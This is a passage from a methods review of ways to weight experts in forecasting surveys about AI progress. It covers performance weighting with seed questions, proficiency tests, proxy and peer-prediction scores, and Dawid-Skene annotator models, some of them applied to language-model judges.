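The gain from performance weighting comes from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions in the 49 studies, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, so performance weighting made calibration slightly worse. But in the earlier set, performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as equally weighted ones. The weights therefore help a lot if the equally weighted forecast is too vague to use, but little if the surveyor mainly wants ranges that can be trusted. They also seem to help point forecasts. Colson and Cooke cite an earlier analysis in which the median of the performance-weighted forecast was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million held-out predictions, though these predictions reuse the same answers in different splits and so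 are far from independent.

Critics who tested performance weights by leaving out one question at a time got less favourable results. Robert Clemen found in 2008 that performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, then no significant difference across 40. Colson and Cooke reply that some of the published calculations disagree with the standard software, and that leaving out one question is biased against performance weights. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight. If the surveyor leaves out one tail, the first expert appears four times as credible as the second, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%.

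The arithmetic is right, but the example depends on an exact tie. After seven heads and three tails, leaving out one toss hardly changes the combined forecast. Still, the tie shows a real weakness, which is that a single observation can decide who gets the weight. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions, eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of those eight received all of it for some sets and none for others. As they acknowledge, cross-validation supports the weighting procedure but not any particular set of weights.

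Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, questioned whether unequal weighting is worthwhile. A reply with the same title (2015) objected that they had not used the extensive public data on experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experiments can settle the matter. They have a point, because the held-out questions are still seed questions. Researchers rarely learn the answers to the questions a study was commissioned to address, so the data cannot show how well skill on seed questions carries over to those questions.

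Performance weighting helps most when one expert stands out. Across the 49 studies, its score on held-out questions was typically 2.1 times that of equal weighting when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 times when it was lower. The number of experts mattered less. Good seed questions also take work. In the ice-sheet study, the team spent more time agreeing on the best set than writing the questions. Cooke and colleagues recommend supervised interviews or workshops and discourage sending questionnaires to large numbers of experts, as most AI surveys do.

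### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

A general test of forecasting skill doesn't need new seed questions for each subject. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by Himmelstein, Karger and colleagues, describes a one-hour test that combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. Some tasks measure sensitivity to base rates (how common something is in general) and the ability to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. These skills predict forecasting accuracy even after accounting for general intelligence.

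*Measuring Forecasting Proficiency* describes the forecasting part of the test. One question asked for the 12-month change in US food prices in May 2024. Respondents give five quantiles, and each error is divided by the historical standard deviation of the series, so that errors on food prices and petrol prices, for example, are on the same scale. The main study had 1,194 participants and seven waves, mostly a week apart, with 32 questions on finance, politics, technology, energy and other subjects. A pilot recruited 170 participants on Facebook. The test takes an hour, but the surveyor can't score the forecasts until the questions resolve, typically some weeks later.

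The latest version of the paper reports that the test explains 75% of the variance between forecasters in their average accuracy on a set of forecasting questions, up from a little over 60% in an earlier version. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87 between predicted and actual accuracy. It does not mean that 75% of forecasts are right, or that choosing people by their test results would cut errors by 75%.

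The figure also depends on the questions and the people. The main study's preregistered plan used answers from the second, fourth and sixth waves to predict accuracy in the first and seventh. Both sets contained short-term questions of the same type, so part of the predictive power comes from that similarity. Domain experts also probably differ less from one another in reasoning ability than the general public does. For example, if the differences that the test predicts were half as large among experts and the unpredictable differences stayed the same, the explained variance would fall to a quarter, and the test would explain 43% of the total instead of 75%.

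The top 20% of test takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. But a third of the superforecasters scored at or below the 75th percentile, so a surveyor who recruited only the top quarter would turn them away.

### Choosing the next test for each person

A long test takes time that respondents could spend on the survey. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues), the full set of reasoning tests takes about 103 minutes, more than twice as long as the median expert spends on a LEAP survey. The paper shows how to shorten the testing with an item response model like those in the previous section, but with the score on each whole test treated as one item.

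The model gives each person a single skill number, θ, and each test an easiness and a discrimination. Leaving aside scores at the very top and bottom, the expected score on a test follows the formula given earlier for the chance of a right answer, and a third number describes how much scores vary around it. The software uses these numbers to calculate how much information each test would provide about a person with a given θ. A hard test provides little information about someone with a low θ, because a low score is almost certain.

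Everyone starts with the test that is most informative about an average person. After each test, the software updates its estimate of θ and chooses the remaining test that is most informative at that level. It can also rank tests by information per minute. Raven's matrices, a set of visual puzzles, are very informative but take 11 minutes, so they rank lower on this measure. Tests of denominator neglect, the tendency to find 9 chances in 100 more attractive than 1 in 10, take only two or three minutes and rank first.

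Most of the time saved comes from dropping uninformative tests. In the pilot group, average scores on the full set of tests correlated at −0.70 with later forecasting errors. A fixed selection of the most efficient tests took 17 minutes and reached −0.61, while a 38-minute selection reached −0.67. Merkle and colleagues tried out the adaptive procedure by replaying the scores of 146 people from the pilot as if the software had chosen their tests one by one. The correlation stopped improving after about an hour of testing. The order of the tests was also nearly the same for everyone, so a surveyor could give all respondents the same short list with little loss of predictive accuracy.

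The results held up in the main study of 1,194 people about eight months later. Merkle and colleagues scored these participants twice, once with test characteristics estimated from the pilot and once with characteristics estimated afresh. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.99 with each other, and each correlated at about −0.67 with forecasting errors. A surveyor can therefore score newcomers immediately without refitting the model.

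A correlation of 0.67 is much higher than the roughly 0.2 found for traits in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. The longer set of tests probably helps, as does having respondents answer similar questions under similar conditions. Carelessness may also raise the correlation, because people who rush do badly on both the tests and the forecasts. The tests are in fact more informative about people of below-average ability. They cannot distinguish among the very best, because anyone who beats the highest score in the pilot gets the same mark as the person who set it. For a panel of AI researchers, such tests may be better at identifying a few poor forecasters than at ranking the rest.

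### Seed questions for AI forecasts

A seed question should require the same kind of judgement as the forecasts the surveyor wants. Hanea and Nane prefer predictions from the same field that resolve soon after the survey. In an AI survey, such a question might ask for the top score on a benchmark in six weeks. Their second choices are past results from the same field and predictions from a neighbouring one. The near-term questions in long-range surveys often resolve too slowly to serve as seed questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores 38 such questions from a 2022 survey of 169 people, but the last of them did not resolve until mid-2025.

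Surveyors can score experts immediately on recent benchmark results, provided the experts haven't seen them. If the results are published, the test may measure memory instead of forecasting skill. An expert who read a model's launch announcement can give a narrow range around the remembered figure, which raises both the calibration and the information score. An equally good forecaster who missed the announcement gets less weight. Following the news may help experts predict next month's benchmark scores, but it is less likely to help with forecasts for 2030. A surveyor could avoid the problem by running a new model on a private test and withholding the result, or by asking an evaluation group for unpublished results. When the answers already exist, Hanea and Nane want a facilitator present. For an unsupervised online survey, predictions that resolve soon are safer because nobody can look up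 the answers.

Hanea and Nane recommend asking seed questions in exactly the same format as the target questions, since skill at one task may not carry over to another. The classical model works with LEAP's 25%, 50% and 75% values, and a quarter of the outcomes should fall in each of the four intervals they create. It is less suited to yes-or-no milestones, because its calibration score then needs many more seed questions. To get probabilities for such milestones, a surveyor could instead use short-dated yes-or-no questions and a Brier score, applying the shrinkage factor because the record will be short.

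Like the shrinkage factor, the calibration score assumes that luck on one question is independent of luck on the next, which is doubtful for benchmark questions. Suppose one unexpectedly strong model pushes four of ten benchmark scores above an expert's 95% values, and the other six outcomes fall evenly on either side of the expert's medians. The calibration score is then 0.008, and a cutoff of 0.05 would remove the expert because of a single surprise. Mixing in questions about chip sales, company spending or the use of AI at work reduces this risk but makes the test less specific to AI capabilities.

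## Scoring forecasters against one another

Once a survey wave closes, the surveyor can score forecasters by comparing their answers with one another. Researchers call the result an intersubjective score. It uses answers to the questions the survey is about, whereas seed questions and proficiency tests show how well people answer other questions. It needs no outcomes, so it is available immediately, even for a question about 2040.

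### Distance from the crowd

The simplest intersubjective score is the proxy score. The surveyor collects ordinary forecasts, combines them into a crowd forecast c, and uses c in place of the outcome. A respondent who gave the probability p scores

(p − c)²,

and lower is better. A crowd's forecast usually beats most of its members' forecasts, so people close to it are likely to be accurate too. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a test by Jens Witkowski and colleagues, who introduced proxy scoring in 2017. They compared pairs of Good Judgment Project forecasters after 30 questions. The one with the better proxy score was also more accurate on other questions in about 65% of pairs.

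Honest answers earn the best expected score if respondents expect the crowd to be right on average. Suppose a respondent believes that an event has probability q, and expects the crowd's forecast to miss q by as much in one direction as in the other. The expected proxy score from reporting r is then

(r − q)² + variance of c,

which is lowest when r = q. But a respondent who believes 80% and expects the crowd to say 50% would expect a penalty of 0.09 for honesty and none for saying 50%. A surveyor can reduce this temptation by using proxy scores to choose weights, without paying people for them.

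Proxy scores can also contain less luck than scores based on outcomes. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the outcome (0 or 1) has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A crowd forecast that is right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, has a variance of 0.01. Scoring against the crowd forecast therefore makes the variance due to luck 21 times smaller when the surveyor compares two respondents' scores on the question. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* supports this argument with simulations and a study of 894 people, in which intersubjective scores measured skill more efficiently than outcome-based scores did.

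Some studies use the expected Brier score instead. This is the average of the Brier scores that a respondent would get under each outcome, weighted by the crowd's probabilities. For a yes-or-no question it equals

c(1 − p)² + (1 − c)p² = (p − c)² + c(1 − c).

The last term is the same for everyone, so the two scores rank people who answer the same yes-or-no questions identically.

### Predicting what others will say

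In reciprocal scoring, respondents predict the forecast of another group, such as people with a good forecasting record. Each respondent gives one number, m, and receives a penalty of (m − g)², where g is the group's combined forecast. The best strategy is to report what one expects the group to say. If the group's members are careful, have the same evidence and are trying to answer correctly, this prediction should be close to one's own forecast of the event. The method depends on this assumption, because a respondent who thinks the group is too sceptical about AI will predict its sceptical answer, and the surveyor will not learn what the respondent believes.

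Ezra Karger and colleagues designed reciprocal scoring in 2021 mainly as an incentive for forecasters on questions that nobody can resolve. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) also proposes intersubjective scores for judgements with no outcome to check, such as how insightful an explanation is.

A surveyor can instead ask each respondent for two answers: their own forecast, and a prediction m of the others' average forecast c. The prediction's score is (m − c)². The respondent's own forecast doesn't enter this score, so they aren't penalized for disagreeing with the crowd. Using the score to measure reliability assumes that people who know what others think also know more about the event. Helmer, Zhu and colleagues, in *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters*, asked people to predict both the average forecaster's answer and superforecasters' answers. They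 found that the accuracy of these predictions was strongly connected to the accuracy of people's own forecasts. Each prediction is an extra answer, however, which is a drawback when the survey budget is fixed.

The two answers together can reveal a well-informed minority. In *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) use the example of asking which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. If the score rewards agreement, someone who knows the correct answer scores higher by saying Florida.

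The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004, rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The main part of the score is

ln(actual share giving the answer / predicted share),

where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. A second part rewards accurate predictions. As an invented example, suppose 30% of respondents say Maine but everyone predicted 10%. The main part is then ln(0.30/0.10) = 1.10 for Maine and ln(0.70/0.90) = −0.25 for Florida.

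Honest answers earn more because people can treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the answer is Maine has reason to expect more people to say Maine than others predict. This holds only if the group is large and its members start from the same assumptions and differ only in their private information. Kong and Schoenebeck assume instead that experts know what non-experts believe. In their method, experts report both their own view and the non-experts' view, and earn more for the better-informed one.

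### One person as accurate as a crowd

*The Wisdom of Many in Few* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2023) tests intersubjective scores in an experiment where everyone forecast the same events at the same times, so nobody gained by answering late. *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2021) gives many of the details. The main analysis covers 175 people recruited online who completed all five waves. Its 11 cross-validation questions concerned politics, the economy and COVID-19.

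People's average expected Brier scores correlated at 0.66 with their actual Brier scores on the same questions. Himmelstein and colleagues then split the 11 questions into groups of five and six in all 462 possible ways. Expected scores on one group predicted actual scores on the other with an average correlation of 0.43, almost as well as actual scores on the first group did.

They then ranked everyone by their expected scores so far and followed the top-ranked person's forecasts in the next wave. The same person came first every time and was about as accurate as the average forecast of a much larger random group. To check that this person wasn't a fluke, they also picked individuals at random from the top 50, and this still improved on picking from the whole sample. Large groups chosen by score were not clearly more accurate than large random groups, so the benefit of choosing by score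 was getting similar accuracy from far fewer answers, which is valuable when answers are expensive.

The improvement came mainly from avoiding people who make large errors. The scores separated poor forecasters from the rest better than they separated good from excellent ones. On a panel of AI researchers who all take the task seriously, there may be fewer large errors to avoid. The test was also favourable because people mostly forecast the same events in every wave, so it gives little evidence of how well a chosen person would do on new questions.

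### Peer-prediction scores

Other scores use patterns of agreement across many questions. Computer scientists developed these peer-prediction scores to pay people for honest answers when nobody can check them. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) tested five of them, including a proxy score, all of which need only ordinary forecasts.

Surrogate scoring treats the crowd as a measurement with a known error rate. The surveyor draws a stand-in outcome z, which is "yes" with the probability that the other respondents' average forecast gives. Suppose z differs from the true outcome with probability e, whether the truth is yes or no. If S(p, z) is the ordinary Brier score against z, the surrogate score is

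[(1 − e) × S(p, z) − e × S(p, 1 − z)] / (1 − 2e).

For example, with an error rate of 0.2, a forecast of 0.9 scores −0.26 if z is yes and 1.08 if z is no. If the true outcome is yes, z will be yes 80% of the time, so the expected score is 0.01, the same as the forecast's Brier score against the true outcome. Forecasters therefore get their best expected score by reporting honestly, for the same reason as under the Brier score. The full version allows different error rates for yes and no, and estimates both from the pattern of answers across questions.

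Correlated agreement compares each respondent with a randomly chosen peer. For yes-or-no answers, the score is

2 × |share of questions where both say yes − (respondent's share of yes) × (peer's share of yes)|,

and higher is better. If both say yes to half the questions, they would both say yes to a quarter of them by chance. If they actually do so on 40%, the score is 2 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.30. Someone who always says yes scores zero. Misreporting on one's own weakens the correlation with the peer, so honest answers earn more. To apply the score to probabilities, Wang and colleagues treat a forecast of 80% as an 80% chance of answering yes. The remaining two scores also measure correlation with a peer.

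The theory behind these scores assumes that the questions are similar but independent of one another, and that respondents' answers are related only through the true outcome. The second assumption rules out shared error. The annotator-skill models in the next section also infer skill from agreement, but among labels rather than forecasts.

Wang and colleagues tested the scores on yes-or-no questions from 14 datasets. For each question, they averaged the forecasts of the people with the best scores, choosing a group equal to 10% of all respondents, or ten people if that was more. They chose the group without using any outcomes. The table gives average Brier scores on the scale from 0 to 2.

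| Forecast | Good Judgment Project (4 datasets) | Hybrid Forecasting Competition (3) | MIT studies (7) | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of everyone | 0.161 | 0.180 | 0.410 | 0.290 |
| Average pushed away from 50% | 0.082 | 0.144 | 0.526 | 0.317 |
| Best by proxy score | 0.082 | 0.159 | 0.344 | 0.230 |
| Best by surrogate score | 0.088 | 0.158 | 0.332 | 0.225 |
| Best by correlated agreement | 0.085 | 0.174 | 0.328 | 0.226 |

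The proxy score in the table measures distance from a statistical model's forecast, which worked better as a reference than simpler crowd forecasts. All five scores led to largely the same group of forecasters, so the choice of score hardly mattered. Depending on the score, the selected group was significantly more accurate than the plain average on eight to ten datasets, and significantly less accurate on one.

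On the Good Judgment Project data, pushing the average forecast away from 50% would have achieved the same gain without scoring anyone. That adjustment made the forecasts less accurate in the MIT studies, where the majority was wrong more often. The MIT studies are closer to a LEAP wave in that people answered all the questions at once. Selecting people improved accuracy there on average, but not in every dataset. In one, it cut the Brier score from 0.35 to between 0.11 and 0.13. In another, where the majority was right on only 62% of questions, it worsened the score from 0.47 to between 0.52 and 0.54.

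The gains were small in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, perhaps because participants answered an average of fewer than 40 yes-or-no questions each. A LEAP member answering five or six questions a month would need about seven months to reach 40.

### When the crowd is wrong together

Any score that rewards agreement can fail when respondents share an error. Suppose a benchmark score turns out to be 90, after the crowd forecast 50, respondent A forecast 55 and respondent B forecast 80. Scoring respondents by their agreement with the crowd would rank A above B, even though B's forecast was closer to the result.

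| | Forecast | Squared distance from the crowd (50) | Squared distance from the outcome (90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 25 | 1,225 |
| B | 80 | 900 | 100 |

The proxy score ranks A far above B, but B was much closer to the outcome. For a forecast x, a crowd forecast c and an outcome y, the two columns are related by

(x − y)² = (x − c)² + 2(x − c)(c − y) + (c − y)².

The last term is the same for everyone, but the middle term is −400 for A and −2,400 for B. The middle term tends to average out over many questions if the crowd is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. But if the crowd underestimates AI progress on every question, the term doesn't average out, and extra questions only make the surveyor more confident in the wrong ranking.

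Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament predicted when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached gold-level performance by July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%. Anyone who had said 30% would have had a much worse proxy score than someone who said 2%, but a much better Brier score (0.49 against 0.96).

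Peer-prediction scores can be wrong in the same way, because people who share an error agree with one another more. Wang and colleagues advise caution when forecasters discuss questions before answering or are computer models trained on similar data. Asking forecasters to predict others' answers partly protects against this. If B says 80 but correctly predicts that the others will say 50, B gets a perfect score for the prediction, but so does anyone else who knows the crowd's opinion, whatever they believe themselves.

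### Scores on questions that nobody could resolve

The same tournament used intersubjective scores on questions about catastrophe and human extinction, some with deadlines as late as 2100. Participants could earn bonuses for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that those who predicted others' forecasts best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from all sources. The median probability of extinction by 2100 was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, so the result seems to favour the superforecasters' view.

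Accuracy at predicting the group's median forecast is weak evidence of skill, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose the median is 1%, and everyone's prediction of it lies halfway between their own forecast and the true median. Someone who believes 1% predicts it perfectly, while someone who believes 15% predicts 8% and is seven points off. The first person looks more skilled only because their view is closer to the median. The participants most worried about AI did overestimate others' forecasts of long-range risks.

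The choice of reference group can also determine which respondent scores better. A respondent who predicts 2% is closer to the superforecasters' median, while one who predicts 5% is closer to the experts'.

When 38 shorter-term questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on them and their views on long-term risk, so these early results did not support either side.

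### Which measure predicts accuracy best

Atanasov and Himmelstein compared the main types of skill measures on the same 515 solo forecasters from the Good Judgment Project, again using one half of each person's questions to predict accuracy on the other half. Test results and education didn't need this split because they don't depend on the questions. The table shows absolute correlations.

| Family | Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
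|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy | Standardised Brier score, all forecasts | 0.74 |
| | First forecast on each question only | 0.62 |
| Comparison with others | Proxy score, all forecasts | 0.60 |
| | First forecast on each question only | 0.52 |
| Behaviour | Size of updates (smaller is better) | 0.45 |
| | Frequency of updates | 0.32 |
| Traits | Reasoning tests | 0.27 |
| | Open-mindedness questionnaire | 0.10 |
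| Expertise | Political knowledge test | 0.10 |
| | Advanced degree | 0.01 |
| | Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

Past accuracy is the best predictor of a forecaster's future accuracy, but proxy scores predict it almost as well and can be calculated before outcomes are known. Respondents' ratings of their own expertise did not help predict accuracy here, although some respondents consistently rated themselves higher than others rated themselves.

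Atanasov and Himmelstein also combined the measures in a statistical model that drops any measure adding too little to the prediction. When no outcomes were available, the proxy score of first forecasts received the most weight, followed by how extreme a person's first forecasts were. People who stayed near the crowd but were more confident tended to be more accurate, though this may partly reflect how the researchers constructed the crowd forecast. Updating habits improved the prediction somewhat, while reasoning tests added very little.

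Once about half the questions had resolved, the model included past accuracy and no longer included the reasoning tests. Proxy scores still had about as much weight as all the measures of past accuracy combined. The researchers calculated these scores on the same questions whose outcomes the model was used to predict. A surveyor can do the same, because forecasters have already given their answers to the unresolved questions.

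The study did not track how the ranking changes with each additional outcome, but the shrinkage formula gives a rough estimate. If half of the questions yields a correlation of 0.74, a record about a third as long should yield 0.60, the same as the proxy score. The average half contained 21 to 57 questions, depending on whether the count includes questions that a person forecast only once. Past accuracy would therefore become a better guide than the proxy score after roughly 7 to 19 resolved questions per person, at least on questions like these.

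These questions suited proxy scores unusually well. In the Good Judgment Project data that Wang and colleagues used, the majority's final forecasts favored the correct answer on 90% to 96% of the yes-or-no questions, so forecasts close to the crowd's rarely favored the wrong one.

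## Annotator-skill models from crowdsourcing

A proxy score compares each respondent with the crowd once. An annotator-skill model repeats the comparison, each time giving more weight to people with good scores and rescoring everyone against the reweighted answer, until the scores barely change. Researchers use such models in crowdsourcing, where clients pay many annotators small sums to label images or texts. Each item has a correct label, but finding it may be expensive. For example, a biopsy can show whether a suspicious spot on a scan is cancer, but asking several radiologists is cheaper and safer.

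The method predates crowdsourcing. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate individual error rates in patient records when nobody knows the true entries. Wilson, Williams and colleagues (1980) gave an early application in *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments*. Ten anaesthetists used patient data to judge whether each of 200 patients was fit for an operation. The researchers estimated each patient's "true" fitness from the judgements alone and placed each anaesthetist on a scale from optimism to pessimism.

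### The Dawid-Skene model

The model has three sets of unknowns: the true label of each item, the share of items with each label, and an error table for each annotator. The error table gives the probability of each answer for each true label. For yes-or-no labels, two numbers determine the whole table: the chance of answering yes when the true label is yes (sensitivity) and the chance of answering no when the true label is no (specificity).

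If the surveyor knew the true labels, counting mistakes would give the error tables. If the surveyor knew the error tables, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each label. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between these two calculations. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, set out the yes-or-no version. The initial probability μ(q) that item q is a yes is simply the share of annotators who said yes. The algorithm then repeats two steps:

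1. Estimate the error tables. An annotator's sensitivity is the sum of μ(q) over the items they labelled yes, divided by the sum of μ(q) over all the items they labelled. Their specificity is the same calculation with 1 − μ(q) and the items they labelled no. The average of μ(q) gives π, the share of items that are a yes.
2. Update the labels. For each item, let a(q) be the probability of the labels it received if the truth is yes, and b(q) the probability if the truth is no. Both are products of numbers from the error tables. The new probability is μ(q) = π a(q) / (π a(q) + (1 − π) b(q)).

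In this invented example, annotators A, B and C say whether six scans show a tumour.

| Scan | A | B | C | Starting probability | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 100% | 98% |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | 100% | 98% |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | 67% | 88% |
| 4 | no | no | yes | 33% | 11% |
| 5 | no | no | no | 0% | 2% |
| 6 | no | yes | no | 33% | 22% |

The starting probabilities add up to 3.33 tumours. A said yes to scans 1, 2 and 3, which account for 2.67 of them, so A's sensitivity is 2.67/3.33 = 0.80. The same calculation for the other entries gives these error tables:

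| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.875 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.625 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The share of scans with a tumour is 3.33/6 = 0.56. For scan 6, the labels have probability 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.054 if there is a tumour and 0.875 × 0.375 × 0.75 = 0.246 if there isn't. Bayes' rule then gives a 22% chance that scan 6 has a tumour.

Scans 4 and 6 each received one yes and two noes, yet scan 6 is now twice as likely to show a tumour. The difference comes mostly from B, who says yes readily. B would miss a real tumour only 10% of the time, compared with 30% for C, so B's no on scan 4 is stronger evidence against a tumour than C's no on scan 6.

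The next round starts from the new probabilities. The fit to the data never gets worse between rounds, which is why Dawid and Skene call the method "slow but sure". The algorithm can still settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so Raykar and colleagues suggest running it from several starting points.

### Weighting annotators of known accuracy

The second step becomes simpler if each annotator has a single known accuracy p(i), the same for both labels. A yes from annotator i then multiplies the odds that the truth is yes by p(i)/(1 − p(i)), and a no divides the odds by the same number. If errors are independent, the surveyor can multiply these factors together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted vote:

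log odds of yes = log prior odds + sum of w(i) over those who said yes − sum of w(i) over those who said no,

where w(i) = ln(p(i)/(1 − p(i))).

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with showing in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors on average when the prior odds are even.

Suppose one annotator who is right 90% of the time says yes, and two who are right 60% of the time say no. The first annotator's answer multiplies the odds of yes by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The other two answers each divide the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, or by 2.25 together. With even prior odds, the odds of yes are 9/2.25 = 4, so the first annotator is right with probability 0.8, although a majority vote would give no. Six annotators who are right 60% of the time would have to say no before the first annotator was more likely wrong than right. If only 20% of similar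 items are a yes, the prior odds are 0.25, and the original three answers leave an even chance of yes.

In practice the surveyor has to estimate the accuracies, and the formula works badly for short records. Someone with ten right answers out of ten has an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight, yet an annotator whose true accuracy is 90% will produce such a record 35% of the time. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse the weight p(i) − 0.5, which cannot exceed 0.5. This is safer, but it cannot take full advantage of one outstanding annotator. The surveyor can also start everyone with a few imaginary answers, which statisticians call a prior. With three imaginary right answers and one wrong one, a record of ten out of ten becomes 13 out of 14, or 93%. The prior pulls estimates from short records towards a common value, as the shrinkage factor does.

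### Difficulty, item features, bias and topic

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that an annotator is equally accurate on every item with the same true label. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, dropped this assumption in a model they call GLAD. The chance that annotator i labels item q correctly is

1 / (1 + exp(−α(i) × β(q))),

where α(i) is skill and β(q), which is always positive, is easiness. An annotator with a skill of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but only 55% of the time if the easiness is 0.1. A negative skill means that the annotator is usually wrong, and the model then counts their yes as evidence for no. GLAD resembles the item response models used for forecasters, except that nobody has to know the right answers.

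Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD on simulated labels for 1,000 images. Every annotator labelled the easy half correctly. On the hard half, good annotators were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. Majority voting got 11.2% of the images wrong, Dawid-Skene 8.4% and GLAD 4.5%. Dawid-Skene made more errors than GLAD because it weights annotators by their accuracy across all images. A bad annotator's average accuracy is 77%, which gives them a third of a good annotator's log-odds weight. On the hard images, where the weights matter, that share should be only about one eighteenth.

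Raykar and colleagues added a classifier that predicts each label from the item's measurable features. Its prediction replaces the overall share π in the second step. The algorithm trains the classifier and estimates the error tables together, so each improves the other. They tested it on 2,115 examples from mammograms with known biopsy results, using five simulated radiologists, two of them experts. The chance that a randomly chosen cancer scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless spot was 0.991 for the new method and 0.962 for majority voting. With one expert and seven novices, the gap widened to 0.967 against 0.872. The gain was much smaller with real radiologists, at 0.944 against 0.937 on 75 breast lesions that four of them had assessed.

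An annotator can also be wrong because of bias, such as a habit of saying yes too readily. Welinder, Branson and colleagues, in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, separate this from competence. In their model, each annotator sees a blurred version of a signal x and says yes if it exceeds a personal threshold. The chance of a yes is

Φ((x − τ) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, τ the annotator's threshold (bias) and σ the amount of blur (lack of competence). The distinction is useful because a surveyor can correct for a known bias but cannot remove blur. GLAD has no threshold, and it did worse than majority voting when simulated annotators differed a lot in bias.

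The same model allows skill to vary by topic. The signal becomes several features, and each annotator has a separate weight for each feature. In one experiment, annotators sorted 200 pictures of imaginary creatures into two classes. Some were told to sort by colour and others by height, and the model recovered the two groups from the labels alone. In another, people said whether photographs showed a duck. Some counted only ducks, some also counted grebes, and some also counted both grebes and geese. Welinder and colleagues call such groups "schools of thought".

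### Comparisons with majority voting

These models often beat majority voting when people do the labelling, but how well they do depends on which model is used. Recent work applies them to language models, with weaker results. The table shows the share of correct labels.

| Task | Annotators | Majority vote | Skill model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a smile genuine or social? | People | 71.9% | GLAD 78.1% | Whitehill and colleagues |
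| Does a photograph show a duck? | People | 68.3% | Multi-feature model 75.4%, GLAD 60.4% | Welinder and colleagues |
| How are two sentences related? (MNLI) | Nine language models | 72.0% | Dawid-Skene 70.7% | Kohli |
| The same task on other sentences (SNLI) | Nine language models | 77.7% | Dawid-Skene 77.6% | Kohli |
| Which explanation fits better? (AlphaNLI) | Nine language models | 88.7% | Dawid-Skene 89.5% | Kohli |
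| Which chatbot answer is better? (RewardBench) | Nine language models | 92.7% | Dawid-Skene 92.7% | Kohli |

The smile result comes from 160 images, so the gain is ten more correct labels. On the duck photographs, GLAD did worse than counting votes, probably because it cannot represent people who share a wrong idea of what a duck is.

The last four rows come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The nine models came from seven families but tended to make the same mistakes. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote on the first dataset would have been right about 94% of the time. Better weights could not close the gap, and even weights based on the models' measured accuracy reached only 72.2%.

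Annotator-skill models look much better in tests with simulated annotators, because the simulation guarantees independent errors. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), Dawid-Skene beat majority voting by six to seven percentage points on labels from simulated annotators, some of whom were adversarial. Without the adversarial annotators, its advantage fell to three or three and a half points. These models are therefore useful partly because they protect against careless or malicious workers, and a panel of AI researchers needs that protection less.

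Researchers who use language models as annotators disagree about how to combine the models' answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid-Skene when the models seem to have different systematic biases. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) estimates each model's accuracy from patterns in the answers, without knowing the correct ones, and reports consistent gains over majority voting. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) uses a simple majority of eleven models, partly because complex methods can fit noise when there are only 10 to 20 fairly good annotators.

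Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, suggest using a small set of items with trusted labels to choose a voting rule. They trained a program to choose among four rules using such a set. On eight fact-checking datasets, it chose the plain majority every time.

### Conditions for correct estimates

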